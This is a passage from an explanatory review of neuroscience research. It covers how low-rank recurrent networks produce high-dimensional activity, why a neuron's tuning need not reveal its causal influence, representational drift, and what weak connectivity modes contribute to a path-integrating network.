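| Flat circle | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Staggered thresholds, positive input passed unchanged | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Staggered thresholds, step | 1 | 3 | 12 | 61 |
| Ring network, step | 2 | 2 | 9 | 41 |
| Variance exactly 1/n over 10,000 components | Not determined | About 1,400 | About 6,100 | About 9,100 |

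The ring network has intrinsic dimension 1, because one angle locates every state on the cycle. Its pre-activations have linear dimension 2, but the linear dimension of its outputs has no upper limit as the network grows. Dinc and colleagues group networks in the current form, like this one, with the flat models, but in this network only the pre-activations are flat.

The network is deterministic and periodic, so the slow fall in variance does not come from noise or chaos. In a simulation with 1,000 units, the first 400 components closely matched the theory. The special rank-two weights are not essential, since Schmutz and colleagues also built a rank-four version in which two of the four latent variables stayed near zero and the other two followed the same kind of cycle.

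High-dimensional activity of this kind lets a downstream area produce a wider range of signals. A single readout unit can weight and sum the square waves to approximate any signal that has the network's period and whose second half is the first half turned upside down, such as a triangle wave. A weighted sum of the two cosine-like pre-activation signals can only produce another cosine at the same frequency.

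But an exponent of 2 is still far from 1.04, so although the ring network shows that two latent variables can produce a power law, it doesn't show that two are enough for the visual cortex.

### What sets the exponent

Schmutz and colleagues next allowed more latent variables and smoother nonlinearities. They spread K latent variables evenly over a unit sphere, drew the embedding weights at random and passed each unit's weighted sum s through

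f(s) = [max(0, s + c)]^p

where c is a bias. The power p sets the smoothness at the threshold. With p = 0 the function is a step, with p = 1 it is a rectified linear unit with a kink, and with p = 2 it curves smoothly away from zero. They conjecture that in a large population, the variance of the n-th component falls as n^(−α), with

α = 1 + (2p + 1)/(K − 1)

For the ring network, p = 0 and K = 2, so the formula gives the correct exponent of 2.

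The effect of p arises because it takes many high-frequency waves to reproduce a jump, fewer to reproduce a kink, and fewer still to reproduce a smooth curve. On a circle, the variance at frequency m falls as 1/m² for a jump and 1/m⁴ for a kink.

The number of latent variables affects how quickly variance falls across components, because a sphere of higher dimension has more independent patterns at each frequency. A circle has two patterns at frequency m, while an ordinary sphere has 2m + 1. For a step on an ordinary sphere, where K = 3, the variance of each pattern falls as 1/m³. About m² patterns have frequencies up to m, so the n-th component has a frequency near √n and its variance falls as n^(−1.5), as the formula predicts.

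Mathematicians had already proved the formula for p = 0 and p = 1 without a bias. Schmutz and colleagues tested other values of p up to 2 in simulations with 20,000 units and two, three or four latent variables. The exponents matched the formula apart from finite-size effects and did not change with the bias.

The table gives the predicted exponent for several combinations.

| Latent variables K | Step (p = 0) | Rectified linear (p = 1) | Rectified and squared (p = 2) |
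|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 8 | 1.14 | 1.43 | 1.71 |
| 22 | 1.05 | 1.14 | 1.24 |
| 26 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| 76 | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.07 |

The exponent for natural images, 1.04, could come from 26 latent variables with step-like neurons or 76 with rectified linear neurons. The exponent for spontaneous activity, 1.14, could come from 8 latent variables with step-like neurons or 22 with rectified linear neurons. Because the neurons' nonlinearity is unknown, a spectrum alone does not determine the number of latent variables, K.

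If the conjecture and its assumptions hold, an exponent of 1.04 requires at least 26 latent variables, since p cannot be negative. This minimum is very sensitive to measurement error. It would be 18 for an exponent of 1.06 and 51 for an exponent of 1.02. The formula assumes that the latent variables are evenly spread and the weights are independent and random, and neither may be true of a real circuit.

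Tanh has no jump or kink, so the variance of successive components on a circle eventually falls faster than any power law. But a steep tanh can resemble a step function over the first several components, so the two may be hard to tell apart in a finite recording.

### The Neural Cross-Encoder

To estimate K directly, Schmutz and colleagues developed the Neural Cross-Encoder, the nonlinear model whose results for gratings and spontaneous activity appeared in the previous section. It divides the recorded neurons into a source group and a target group. A feedforward network with three hidden layers reads the source neurons and produces K latent variables, z. The model then predicts each target neuron's activity as

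activity = f(weighted sum of z) + baseline

where f is the rectified power function above. Training adjusts the weights, biases and baselines, as well as a single power p for all the neurons. The analyst repeats the fit with different values of K and looks for the smallest one that predicts the target neurons well.

Predicting the activity of one group of neurons from that of another discards variability the groups do not share. For responses to stimuli, the source and target activity also came from different presentations of the same stimulus, which removed shared fluctuations unrelated to the stimulus, such as those caused by running.

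The last stage has only one layer so that K measures the linear dimension of the pre-activations. A deeper network could transform the latent variables nonlinearly before they reached the neurons, and K would then be closer to the intrinsic dimension. In a test on data simulated from the ring network, with rectified linear outputs instead of steps, the method recovered the two latent variables up to scale and a constant shift. These two explained all the variance, while a linear model needed more than two.

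#### Results in the visual cortex

The recordings came from three mice and averaged 19,223 neurons per session in the primary and higher visual areas. Each fit used 500 source and 1,000 target neurons. The table lists the number of latent variables needed to reach 95% of the explainable variance, with standard deviations. Explainable variance is the most variance that the models could predict with any number of latent variables.

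| Condition | Neural Cross-Encoder | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting gratings | 5.5 ± 1.2 | 13.9 ± 3.0 |
| Spontaneous activity | 7.0 ± 1.0 | 7.5 ± 2.0 |
| Natural images | 93.9 ± 6.0 | 48.0 ± 13.1 |

Responses to the gratings are the clearest case of a few latent variables producing activity of higher linear dimension. In one session, a nonlinear model with four latent variables explained 97% of the explainable variance, compared with 84% for a linear model with the same number. The small number of latent variables fits the experiment, since the gratings differed only in direction.

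For natural images, Schmutz and colleagues regard the linear model's lower figure of 48.0 as an underestimate because the model explained less of the variance overall. The lower figure therefore does not mean that the linear model found a simpler description. The nonlinear model also needed many latent variables: in one session, it explained about 55% of the explainable variance with 8 latent variables and 91% with 32.

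In spontaneous activity, the latent variables correlated with the mouse's running speed, perhaps because both depend on arousal. With four latent variables, the strongest correlation between a latent variable and running speed in each of four sessions ranged from 0.48 to 0.87 in absolute value.

Schmutz and colleagues conclude that a few latent variables, passed through the neurons' nonlinearity, explain the high-dimensional spontaneous activity. Comparing the two models supports this only weakly, because the nonlinear model needed almost as many latent variables as the linear one. The linear model also needed surprisingly few. If the variance of 1,000 neurons followed a power law with exponent 1.14, seven components would hold only about 47% of it. The models probably missed much of the power law's slowly falling tail, which is hard to predict from 500 neurons and 10 to 15 minutes of recording.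 The result therefore applies to the predictable part of the activity, and the tail may have another origin.

The conjecture allows a rough check of these figures. With 94 latent variables, an exponent of 1.04 implies p ≈ 1.4, between a kink and a smooth curve. Seven latent variables cannot give an exponent below 1.17, even with a step. The measured exponent of 1.14 is close to that limit, but it would require neurons that switch almost completely on and off. This comparison is also inconclusive because the exponents and the latent variables come from different experiments.

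#### Limits of the fits

Schmutz and colleagues warn that a low-dimensional model for natural images may exist even though they did not find one. Each session provided at most a few thousand training examples, and the fit can get stuck in a poor solution. More data or a different kind of model might reduce the figure of 93.9.

The choice of neurons also matters. For gratings and images, the model used neurons with reliable responses. In a typical session, stimuli accounted for 49% of the variance in the 1,000 most responsive cells but only 3% in the 10,000th most responsive cell. The results may not hold for the many weakly responsive neurons, which also contribute to the dimension of the full population.

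### Variance uncorrelated with the latent variables

Manley and colleagues' other finding, that half of the variance was uncorrelated with behaviour, seems to imply that the cortex carries many variables unrelated to what the animal is doing. Dinc and colleagues reproduced the same pattern with ten latent variables and no noise. They sampled κ from a ten-dimensional unit sphere and gave each unit the activity

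r_i = sin(Σ_p M_ip κ_p)

with random embedding weights. Only the first ten principal components had noticeable correlations with the latent variables. About half of the variance lay in later components, which were almost uncorrelated with κ even though κ determined them completely.

Correlation measures only linear relationships. On a circle, for example, cos 3θ is uncorrelated with both cos θ and sin θ, although θ determines all three. The sine in the embedding similarly produces cubic and higher-order patterns on the sphere. In a very large population, the first ten components contain the part of the activity that is linear in κ, and all later components are uncorrelated with κ.

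The split of variance between the first ten components and the rest depends on the size of the embedding weights. When the weights have a standard deviation of 1, the first ten components of a very large population hold 89% of the variance. At 1.6 they hold about half, and at 2 only 28%. The remaining variance is spread over hundreds of components, the first 210 of which have equal shares. The even split in the simulation therefore results from the choice of weights and is not a general property of ten latent variables.

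With 50 latent variables, the linear dimension rose almost steadily as the network grew to 10,000 units. Larger weights or a different nonlinearity gave similar growth with only 5 to 10 latent variables. Dinc and colleagues also checked that the embedding preserved distances on the sphere, so the high dimension did not come from a jagged surface.

The sphere has no dynamics, so Dinc and colleagues also trained noisy low-rank networks to sort sequences of numbers. The linear dimension rose with the number of units but not with the rank, regardless of sequence length. Some of the growth might come from the noise, which can add variance in every direction. In a third simulation, low-rank networks with random weights produced irregular activity in which nearby trajectories moved apart. Their linear dimension grew approximately as a power of the number of units, although Dinc and colleagues expect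 it could level off in larger networks. They suggest that parts of a brain's connectivity that no task has yet shaped may behave this way.

These simulations show that a lack of correlation with behaviour is weak evidence for extra latent variables. A better test is to try to predict the later components from behaviour with a nonlinear model. In the sphere simulation, such a model would succeed given enough data. If it failed on cortical data, the cause could be additional latent variables or unmeasured aspects of behaviour.

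### Codes that may really be high-dimensional

Curvature can make activity look high-dimensional, so Fadanni and colleagues adapted a method for estimating intrinsic dimension to account for it. The original method counts how many pairs of data points lie within a given distance of each other. For points spread evenly over a sphere, theory gives how this count grows with distance in each dimension, and fitting that relationship to the data gives an estimate. Because curvature makes the estimate too high, they applied the method to small neighbourhoods, which are almost flat, and discarded any that still appeared curved. For a two-dimensional sheet rolled into a spiral, the original method estimated 2.73 dimensions and the local version estimated 2.04.

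They also trained a 256-unit network to respond in the direction of a stimulus as soon as it appeared. Its state depended mainly on the response direction and the time within the trial, so the expected dimension was about 2. A linear method gave 7 dimensions and the local method gave 2.35, so most of the apparent dimensions came from curvature.

By contrast, when Fadanni and colleagues applied the same method to visual cortex data from one mouse in Stringer and colleagues' experiment, they still found that the responses to natural images were high-dimensional. A smooth embedding of a few latent variables would not produce this result, because it cannot raise the intrinsic dimension above the number of variables. However, noise could raise the estimate. In the trained network, small-scale noise raised another common method's estimate to 7.03 dimensions.

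The Neural Cross-Encoder, which predicts activity instead of measuring distances, gave a similar result. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is good evidence that the responses to natural images involve many variables.

These variables need not belong to the recurrent dynamics. In the current form, the pre-activations depend on the smoothed input v as well as on κ. Thousands of different photographs provide a high-dimensional input, so the pre-activations can fill many dimensions even if the recurrent weights have low rank. The Neural Cross-Encoder does not separate κ from v, so many of its 93.9 latent variables may come directly from the images. *The fractal brain* raises a related concern that the power law describes average responses to flashed images, not how the activity develops over time.

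Activity in a sensory area may have many dimensions because they allow the area to distinguish many images. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* argues that understanding the whole sensory code requires looking beyond its leading dimensions. An analyst can always add latent variables to a model to capture more dimensions, but *Building population models for large-scale neural recordings* points out that this may make the model harder to interpret.

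Recordings from flies suggest that high-dimensional activity may also come from many local circuits, each with its own latent variables. *The spatial and temporal structure of neural activity across the fly brain* reports that most neurons' activity followed running and flailing. The activity not directly correlated with behaviour was high-dimensional and came from small clusters of neighbouring neurons, which may correspond to genetically defined cell types. A random embedding of a few shared variables would spread the later components across the whole population. Small clusters fit better with separate local circuits, although an embedding with spatially organised weights might also produce them.

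Dinc and colleagues propose stimulation as a more direct test. If only a few latent variables drive the recurrent dynamics, then stimulation should have lasting effects in only a few directions, however many dimensions normal activity occupies. Its effects in any other direction should fade on the timescale of single neurons. The experiment would require precise control of thousands of individual cells, which they expect only from a new generation of tools.

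## Why a unit's tuning does not show its causal role

A unit's embedding weights set its tuning, but its influence on the latent variables depends on its encoding weights. A unit can therefore be strongly tuned without influencing the latent variables, or influence them a lot despite having flat tuning. An experimenter who uses tuning to decide which neurons to stimulate may choose the wrong ones.

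### The encoding subspace

The K rows of N span the encoding subspace. The matrix P = Nᵀ(NNᵀ)⁻¹N projects any state r onto this subspace, splitting r into a part inside it, Pr, and a part orthogonal to it, (I − P)r. For two units with encoding weights (½, ½), the state (0.9, 0.1) splits into (0.5, 0.5) and (0.4, −0.4). Since NP = N, the latent variables κ = Nr depend only on Pr.

Dinc and colleagues prove that a change outside the subspace never reaches κ. As in the earlier comparison of the states (1, 0) and (0, 1), two copies of a network that start with the same κ and receive the same input also receive the same drive from then on. If their states differ by δ, with Nδ = 0, subtracting one copy's equation from the other's cancels the drive and leaves only the leak:

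τ dδ/dt = −δ, so δ(t) = δ(0) e^(−t/τ)

Less than 1% of the difference remains after 5τ, which is 50 milliseconds for units with a time constant of 10 milliseconds. The proof holds for any embedding map and changes of any size.

This result holds only in the rate form, with exactly low-rank weights and equal time constants. In the current form, as shown earlier, a remainder orthogonal to M can flip a memory. If time constants differ, opposite changes in two units fade at different speeds, so κ shifts as they do. Even then, a unit whose encoding weights are all zero has no influence, because its activity does not enter any unit's drive.

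The theorem is about changes in activity, which can differ from the currents an experimenter injects. Suppose two units have equal encoding weights and each has activity tanh(1.91) = 0.957. Adding 1 to one unit's input and subtracting 1 from the other's changes their activities by about +0.04 and −0.23. κ therefore falls slightly, even though the injected currents sum to zero.

Activity outside the encoding subspace has no effect on the latent variables κ, but a decoder could still read κ accurately from it. When κ changes slowly, this activity is close to (I − P)E(κ, u), which usually varies with κ. A nonlinear embedding makes such variation hard to avoid, because the activity then does not fit within any K-dimensional subspace.

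### A tuned unit with no influence

In the one-bit memory from earlier, every unit has embedding weight 2 and encoding weight 1/D. If we add a unit with embedding weight 2 and encoding weight 0, its activity settles at tanh(2κ), like that of every other unit, so we cannot identify it from any recording of the network's normal activity. If stimulation forces this unit from 0.957 to −0.957, κ stays at 0.957 because the unit's encoding weight is 0. The unit's activity crosses zero again after 0.69τ and returns to 0.957.

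Stimulating one coding unit would look much the same as stimulating one redundant unit, because reversing the activity of one of 1,000 coding units changes κ by only 0.002. The difference appears when an experimenter stimulates large groups. Suppose a network has 1,000 coding units and 1,000 redundant ones, all with an activity of 0.957, and stimulation briefly reverses the activity of some of them.

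| Units reversed | κ immediately afterwards | Memory after the units settle |
|---|---|---|
| 600 coding units | −0.19 | Negative |
| All 1,000 redundant units | 0.957 | Positive |
| 600 units chosen at random from all 2,000 | About 0.38 | Positive |

Choosing units by their tuning is no better than the random choice in the last row, because all 2,000 units have the same tuning. When the attempt fails, the experimenter might conclude that this population does not store the memory, although targeting the right 600 units would have flipped the memory.

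Selecting units by their tuning can also miss influential ones. A unit with embedding weight 0 and encoding weight 1/D has zero activity in both memories, so it would be excluded. Yet forcing 1,000 such units to −1 would lower κ from 0.957 to −0.04 and flip the memory.

A unit with no influence on κ can still be useful. Dinc and colleagues suggest that a brain region may use these redundant neurons to send the results of its computation to another region. Stimulating them could then briefly change the animal's behaviour while leaving the memory intact.

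### Redundant units among dense random connections

To test whether redundant units still have no influence when the weights are not exactly low-rank, Dinc and colleagues added 100 redundant units to their 100-unit network trained on the two-bit flip-flop. They drew each new embedding weight from the values −1, 0 and 1 with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, so about 20 of the new units were tuned to each bit. They set the new units' encoding and input weights to zero. They then added random weights throughout the network, with a standard deviation about twice that of the structured weights. A wiring diagram of the resulting network would show many strong connections from the redundant units to the coding units.

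The stimulation pattern was chosen from the units' tuning, as an experimenter would have to do. One 5-millisecond pulse to the coding units switched the memory, and readouts from both groups showed the new state. Repeated pulses to the redundant units over 100 milliseconds did not switch it. The readout from the redundant units was wrong during the pulses and correct again afterwards, while the readout from the coding units stayed correct throughout.

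The theorem does not cover this network, because the random weights let redundant units affect coding ones. Averaging over the coding units can explain why the effect on the memory was so small. Suppose a one-bit memory with 100 coding units receives connections from 20 redundant units, with random weights whose standard deviation is 0.05, about the value in the simulation. Switching all 20 redundant units from 1 to −1 changes the input to a typical coding unit by about 0.45, up or down. The average change over the 100 coding units is about 0.045, whereas a constant input must exceed 0.53 to remove a memory.

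This protection depends on the connections having both positive and negative weights. If they all had a weight of +0.05, the same switch would change every coding unit's input by −2, more than enough to flip the memory. Excitatory neurons in the cortex have only positive effects on their direct targets, so cancellation there would have to involve inhibitory neurons. Dinc and colleagues also note that much stronger random weights would eventually overwhelm the latent dynamics. Their simulation covers only one network under two patterns of stimulation, so it illustrates that connected, well-tuned units can lack influence but does not establish how common this is.

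### Networks trained on one task

Redundant units were rare in networks that Dinc and colleagues had not modified. They compared each unit's encoding, embedding and input weights in 50 networks of 100 units trained on the three-bit flip-flop. The three pairwise correlations were 0.87, 0.90 and 0.97, so even in the least correlated pair, one set of weights accounts for 76% of the variance in the other. Some units had encoding and embedding weights near zero, so they were neither tuned nor influential, but few if any were tuned without being influential. Tuning is therefore a good first guide to which units are influential in such a network.

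This may be because gradient descent changes each connection in proportion to the sending unit's activity and an error signal at the receiving unit. Two units with the same activity therefore get the same changes to their outgoing weights, and a strongly tuned unit is unlikely to keep outgoing weights of zero.

The same mechanism could hide redundancy in this analysis. Dinc and colleagues trained full-rank networks, then fitted low-rank networks to their activity. If a full-rank network contained a coding unit and a redundant unit with identical activity, the fit would tend to divide the encoding weight between them. Comparing the effects of silencing units in the original full-rank networks would avoid this problem.

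The result does not extend to every direction of activity in a trained network either. In Langdon and Engel's decision network, for example, pushing activity along a motion decoder's axis had little effect on choices. The brain also performs many tasks and sends signals between regions, so it has more uses for redundant neurons than a network trained on a single flip-flop task.

### When tuning changes over time

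Neurons can change their tuning over days or weeks while the animal's behaviour stays the same, which neuroscientists call representational drift. One possible explanation is that the embedding weights, which determine a unit's tuning, change while the encoding weights, which determine its influence, do not. Units can then acquire new tuning curves while the latent variables still follow nearly the same equation.

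For one latent variable, write the encoding weight of unit i as n_i/D, as before, and suppose its embedding weight changes by a small amount Δm_i. The rate of change τ dκ/dt then shifts by approximately

κ × average of n_i s_i Δm_i

where s_i is the slope of the unit's nonlinearity at its current input. The latent dynamics survive if this average is zero. Dinc and colleagues prove that, in a very large network, it is enough for n_i Δm_i to average zero among units with the same slope. With several latent variables, this must hold for the encoding weights of each one. The remaining error is of the order of Δm², so the guarantee covers only small changes.

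The slopes matter because a saturated unit contributes little. Suppose n_i = 1 for every unit. Half the units have slope 0.1 and their embedding weights increase by 0.5, while the other half have slope 0.9 and their embedding weights decrease by 0.5. The changes sum to zero, but when each change is multiplied by its unit's slope, the average is −0.2, so the feedback weakens.

In the one-bit memory, all units start with the same weights and therefore the same slope, so only the average change matters to a first approximation. When every embedding weight changes by 1.2 from its starting value of 2, the effect depends on the directions of the changes. If half the weights rise to 3.2 and the other half fall to 0.8, both memories survive but move inward from ±0.957 to about ±0.77. If all the weights fall to 0.8, both memories disappear.

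#### Drift in simulated networks

Dinc and colleagues tested three kinds of drift in the embedding weights of three-bit flip-flop networks: random changes, changes only in directions orthogonal to the encoding subspace, and changes only in directions within it. They scaled all three to the same overall size. They built networks of up to 300,000 units by resampling units from their trained 100-unit networks, keeping each unit's weights together and reducing the encoding weights to compensate for the larger number of units.

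Each network ran for 2,000 time steps before an abrupt change to its embedding weights, then for another 4,000. The score was the share of the last 2,000 steps in which all three remembered bits were correct, which would be one in eight by chance. The standard deviation of the changes ranged from 0.001 to 10. The largest original embedding weights were about 1 in size, so changes with a standard deviation near 1 altered the tuning of most units.

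Networks with a few hundred units tolerated orthogonal changes, but tolerating fully random changes required a few thousand units. No network tolerated changes within the encoding subspace, even with 300,000 units.

The formula above explains this pattern. With random changes, n_i Δm_i averages out across units, leaving an error proportional to 1/√D. For example, if the encoding weights n_i are near 1 and the changes have a standard deviation of 0.5, the error is about 0.05 in a network of 100 units and 0.005 in one of 10,000. Orthogonal changes cancel exactly before the slopes are taken into account, so fewer units are enough. Changes within the subspace follow the pattern of the encoding weights, so their effects add up however large the network is.

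The amount of change in tuning poorly predicted the damage to the network's memories. In the two-bit network of 100 units, a change orthogonal to the encoding subspace, with a standard deviation of 0.8, altered the selectivity of many units. All four memories remained, though closer to the origin. A change within the encoding subspace, with a standard deviation of only 0.1, altered tuning much less but eliminated all four memories.

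Drift also affects decoders. A linear decoder whose weights lie in the encoding subspace keeps working if the latent dynamics persist. A decoder that also uses activity outside the subspace may be more accurate at first, because it can use information from redundant units, but it can fail as their tuning changes. The first decoder could therefore be better for a brain–machine interface, which controls a device from neural activity, even if it is slightly less accurate when fitted.

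This model of drift makes the strong assumption that all the connections onto a unit change together, in proportion to the encoding weights of the units that send them. Changing the embedding weight of unit i by Δm_i while keeping every encoding weight fixed changes the connection from unit j to unit i by Δm_i n_j/D. The theorem does not cover independent changes at each synapse. Dinc and colleagues also point out that it is unclear whether drift in the brain is random or follows a particular structure.

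### Stimulating chosen neurons in mice

Experimenters can now test the effect of tuning directly. They make neurons sensitive to light, measure each cell's responses under a microscope and then use holographic light patterns to activate chosen cells while the animal performs a task.

Bounds and Adesnik (2025), in *Network influence determines the impact of cortical ensembles on a stimulus detection*, used this method in the primary visual cortex of mice trained to detect visual stimuli. Stimulating groups of highly visually sensitive neurons did not affect behaviour more than stimulating randomly chosen groups. A larger effect was expected because a readout that gave more weight to sensitive neurons would have detected the stimuli better than a plain average. The best predictor of a group's effect on detection was its effect on activity in the surrounding network.

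Bounds and Adesnik conclude that downstream areas add up activity in the visual cortex without favouring the more informative neurons, and comparisons with decoding models support this. The conclusion is consistent with tuning and influence being separate, but low-dimensional recurrent dynamics aren't needed to explain it. A downstream area that only counted spikes would respond most to the groups of neurons that activated the most other neurons.

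Dinc and colleagues cite an earlier version of Bounds and Adesnik's study as showing that stimulation disrupted behaviour when neurons were targeted by their contribution to the network, but not when they were targeted by tuning. That is too strong. Bounds and Adesnik compared sensitive groups with random ones and found that network influence predicted the results, but they did not choose the groups by influence. Some groups may also have responded more strongly to the light, which could have increased their effects on both the network and behaviour. A better test would measure each group's influence in advance, select groups with high and low influence but similar tuning, and match how strongly the light activates them.

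Another experiment found effects from neurons with little apparent tuning. *A latent pool of neurons silenced by sensory-evoked inhibition can be recruited* describes stimulating neurons with light in the barrel cortex, which processes signals from the whiskers, while mice made choices based on whisker stimuli. The researchers activated one of two groups of 30 neurons, which they had picked from the light-responsive cells with the highest and lowest selectivity scores. They intended one group to prefer whiskers on the opposite side of the face and the other to prefer whiskers on the same side. Few cells responded strongly to both light and touch, so many of the chosen neurons were probably only weakly selective.

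The effect on perception came mainly from neurons with no sensory or movement-related activity during the task. Inhibition suppressed these neurons especially strongly while the mouse processed a stimulus. A model unit can behave similarly if a strong negative bias keeps it on the flat part of its nonlinearity. For example, tanh(2κ − 5) is close to −1 in both states of the one-bit memory, so the unit appears untuned. It can still have a large encoding weight, and if it does, stimulation strong enough to overcome the bias would move κ.

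Both results are compatible with some tuned neurons having strong effects. In other experiments on mouse visual cortex, stimulating cells chosen for their stimulus preference activated a broad network and produced the matching behaviour even without a visual stimulus. Those cells may have combined strong tuning with strong influence, as units in the trained flip-flop networks did. *The logic of recurrent circuits in the primary visual cortex* describes a way to study how tuning and influence are related. The researchers stimulated small groups of neurons that differed in orientation tuning and spacing, without visual input, and measured how the surrounding cells responded.

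The effect of activating a group of neurons can also depend on the stimulus and the animal's behavioral state. *The influence of cortical activity on perception depends on behavioral state* reports that activating visually responsive neurons with similar tuning improved the detection of faint stimuli and impaired the detection of high-contrast ones, but only when the mice were highly engaged in the task. In a latent model, fixed encoding weights determine how far a perturbation moves κ, but the subsequent dynamics depend on the input and on κ's starting value. A perturbation that flips a memory when κ is near the boundary between two basins may leave the memory unchanged when κ is far from it.

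### How many directions of perturbation matter

The stimulation test that Dinc and colleagues propose rests on the prediction that effective perturbations span only K dimensions. The equations make this precise for small pushes. If stimulation changes the activity by δ at time zero, the latent variables change by Nδ, and all later effects on the network follow from those K numbers. The difference from an unstimulated run is therefore

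Δr(t) = e^(−t/τ) δ + H(t) Nδ

where H(t) is a D by K matrix that depends on the starting state and the input. The part that fades with time constant τ can point in any direction. Once it has gone, the responses to any number of stimulation patterns span at most K dimensions.

An experimenter could apply 100 patterns from the same starting state, wait about 5τ and subtract the unstimulated activity. If the network has two latent variables, the singular value decomposition of the 100 responses should have only two singular values above the noise. A reliable third value would contradict the two-variable model. The analyst must fix the number of latent variables, K, beforehand from a fit to other data, because otherwise a larger K could accommodate any result. A count that kept rising as the experimenter added patterns would be evidence against low-dimensional recurrent dynamics in general. A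 lasting response to one pattern that a fitted model places outside the encoding subspace would be weaker evidence, since the fit may have the wrong N.

The count could be too high or too low. Large pushes can produce responses that span more than K dimensions, because a nonlinear embedding curves the activity, and weak random connections can add small further dimensions. Fast latent variables make the count too low. At either stable state of the one-bit memory, a small push inside the encoding subspace fades with a time constant of 1.2τ, hardly slower than one outside it, so the experimenter might count no effective dimensions. The test works best on slow latent variables, or with pushes large enough to move the network from one memory to another.

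Behaviour alone is a less precise measure. *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?* reports that mice trained to detect direct stimulation of the barrel cortex could detect the activation of about 14 neurons, and performance levelled off at about 37. K can still be 1 even though the experimenters could use arbitrary groups of neurons, because any sufficiently large group will move a single latent variable if each neuron adds a similar amount to it.

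If mice could tell many such groups apart, that would be stronger evidence against a small K. Even then, training might have created new latent variables, since the mice needed fewer neurons for detection as they learned. The experimenter would therefore need to measure the network's responses to stimulation before training.

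## What higher-rank connections contribute

A network trained without constraints on its weights usually has a full-rank weight matrix. A few of the matrix's modes, the rank-one terms of its singular value decomposition, are often much stronger than the rest. Analysts tend to treat those few as the mechanism and the others as leftover complexity. One way to test this view is to delete the weaker modes and see whether the network still works.

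Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, applied this test to networks that had learned to track their position. Two modes produced most of the dynamics, but accurate performance depended on many of the weaker modes.

### An agent that tracks its position

The task imitates an experiment with mice. An agent moves along a track 200 units long and must stop in a reward zone between 95 and 105 to earn a reward. At each step it chooses to stop or go, and if it goes, its speed is random. A recurrent network receives the speed of the last move and signals that mark the ends of the track and the delivery of a reward. On half of the trials, a cue also switches on inside the reward zone. On the uncued trials, the agent has to add up its speeds to work out where it is, which is called path integration.

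Hawes and Nolan trained 162 models by reinforcement learning. The models had 64, 256 or 512 recurrent units and varied in their nonlinearity and number of layers. Hawes and Nolan analyzed only the models that earned more than 95% of the available reward, which were about half of them. The most detailed results come from one agent with 512 rectified linear units. It still stopped in the right place when its speeds were half or double those in training, so it was tracking distance rather than elapsed time.

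### Clamping principal components

The first two principal components of the agent's activity traced a loop, and each point on the loop corresponded to a place on the track. Hawes and Nolan tested whether these components controlled behaviour by clamping them. At every step they converted the activity into principal components, replaced the chosen values and converted the result back. The altered activity then determined both the agent's action and the network's next state.

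When the first two components were clamped at values that normally occur far from the reward zone, the agent never stopped on the track. Clamping them at values from just before or inside the zone made it stop everywhere. On cued trials, the agent responded to the cue only when the clamped values corresponded to a place near the zone. These results are strong causal evidence that the two leading latent variables control stopping.

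However, two components were not enough to perform the task. With four components free and the rest clamped at their averages, the network still tracked location but earned less reward. It needed 15 components to earn over 99% of the reward at the training speeds and more than 35 components at unfamiliar speeds.

Clamping single components showed that the variance a component explains is a poor guide to its importance. The third component, which carried speed, appeared to matter only at unfamiliar speeds. The sixth explained 4.1% of the variance, but clamping it cut uncued performance by 93%. Location remained readable from the activity, so this component may help turn location into action. The activity also stayed on its usual path, so the clamp is unlikely to have worked by pushing the network into an abnormal state. By contrast, multiplying all the recurrent weights by 1.1 drove the activity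 far from that path and left 12.8% of the reward. Clamping had similar effects across 92 successfully trained models.

### Small groups of influential units

Hawes and Nolan also measured each unit's influence by silencing its output to the other recurrent units, leaving its connections to the output layers intact, and recording how far the most likely stopping place moved. Units with similar activity, or with similar loadings (weights in a principal component), could differ greatly in influence.

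Changing less than 2% of the units, chosen by their influence, shifted the stopping place predictably. In one test, the outputs of eight of the 512 units were scaled up or down. Groups chosen by their loadings had to be larger. This difference is partly due to the selection method, since choosing by influence picks units for their effect on stopping. But the selection was based on single units at one fixed speed, and it still predicted the effects of changing several units together.

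In the flip-flop networks of Dinc and colleagues, by contrast, strongly tuned units almost always seemed influential. But Hawes and Nolan silenced units in the original networks, which can reveal differences that don't appear in fitted encoding weights. Their result shows that tuning can be a poor guide to influence even in a network trained on a single task, which is consistent with the encoding-subspace theorem.

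### Deleting the weaker modes

In the trained networks, the two largest singular values were on average 5.2 times the mean of the others. The output patterns of these two modes closely matched the first two principal components. Activity along these modes followed the agent's location and contained almost no information about its speed, while activity along some later modes contained much more.

Hawes and Nolan then rebuilt the recurrent weights from only the strongest modes. With five modes, the agent earned over 75% of the reward at the training speeds. Its first stops fell in the reward zone, but it made many unnecessary stops afterwards. The agent needed at least 224 modes to earn over 99% of the reward.

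Truncation caused larger failures at unfamiliar speeds. At half speed, a network with 128 modes earned no reward on uncued trials, and the truncated networks either never stopped or tended to stop too late. At double speed they stopped too early, and they needed more than 128 modes to match the full network's accuracy on the first stop. Low-rank networks still did well on cued trials.

### How later modes correct errors

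To test what the weaker modes contribute, Hawes and Nolan simulated the agent moving at constant speed, then changed its speed for a single step. In the full network, activity along the first two modes overshot or undershot the correct position, then returned to it on the next step. When they cut the weights to two modes just before that next step, the error remained. Keeping four modes reduced the error, but matching the full network required more than 224 modes.

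A simple model shows how losing such a correction could produce the failures at unfamiliar speeds. Suppose the agent's speed v averages 1 during training, and its position estimate advances by 1 + 1.2(v − 1) at each step. This advance is correct at the average speed, but too large at higher speeds and too small at lower ones. A second variable can fix this by storing v − 1 for one step and then subtracting 0.2(v − 1) from the estimate.

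Without the correction, errors mostly cancel as long as the speed varies around 1. But at half speed, the estimate advances by 0.4 per step instead of 0.5, so it reaches 100 when the agent is at 125. At double speed, it advances by 2.2 instead of 2 and reaches 100 when the agent is at 91. The truncated networks made the same kinds of error, stopping late at low speed and early at high speed. In the real network, the size and direction of the error also depended on location.

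The correction came from many weak connections. Hawes and Nolan rewrote the weight matrix to show how strongly each mode drives itself and the other modes. The first two modes strongly excited themselves and received small inputs from many later ones. At half speed, removing either mode's self-excitation reduced uncued reward to zero, as did removing the inputs it received from later modes. Removing the inputs to later modes had almost no effect.

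An agent trained on a two-dimensional maze gave similar results. With 64 modes it earned the maximum reward, but its routes were inefficient and its location was harder to decode. After a one-step change in speed, the error along the first mode stayed below 0.2 activity units with the full weights but exceeded 1.0 with only two modes.

### Why truncation can overstate the rank a network needs

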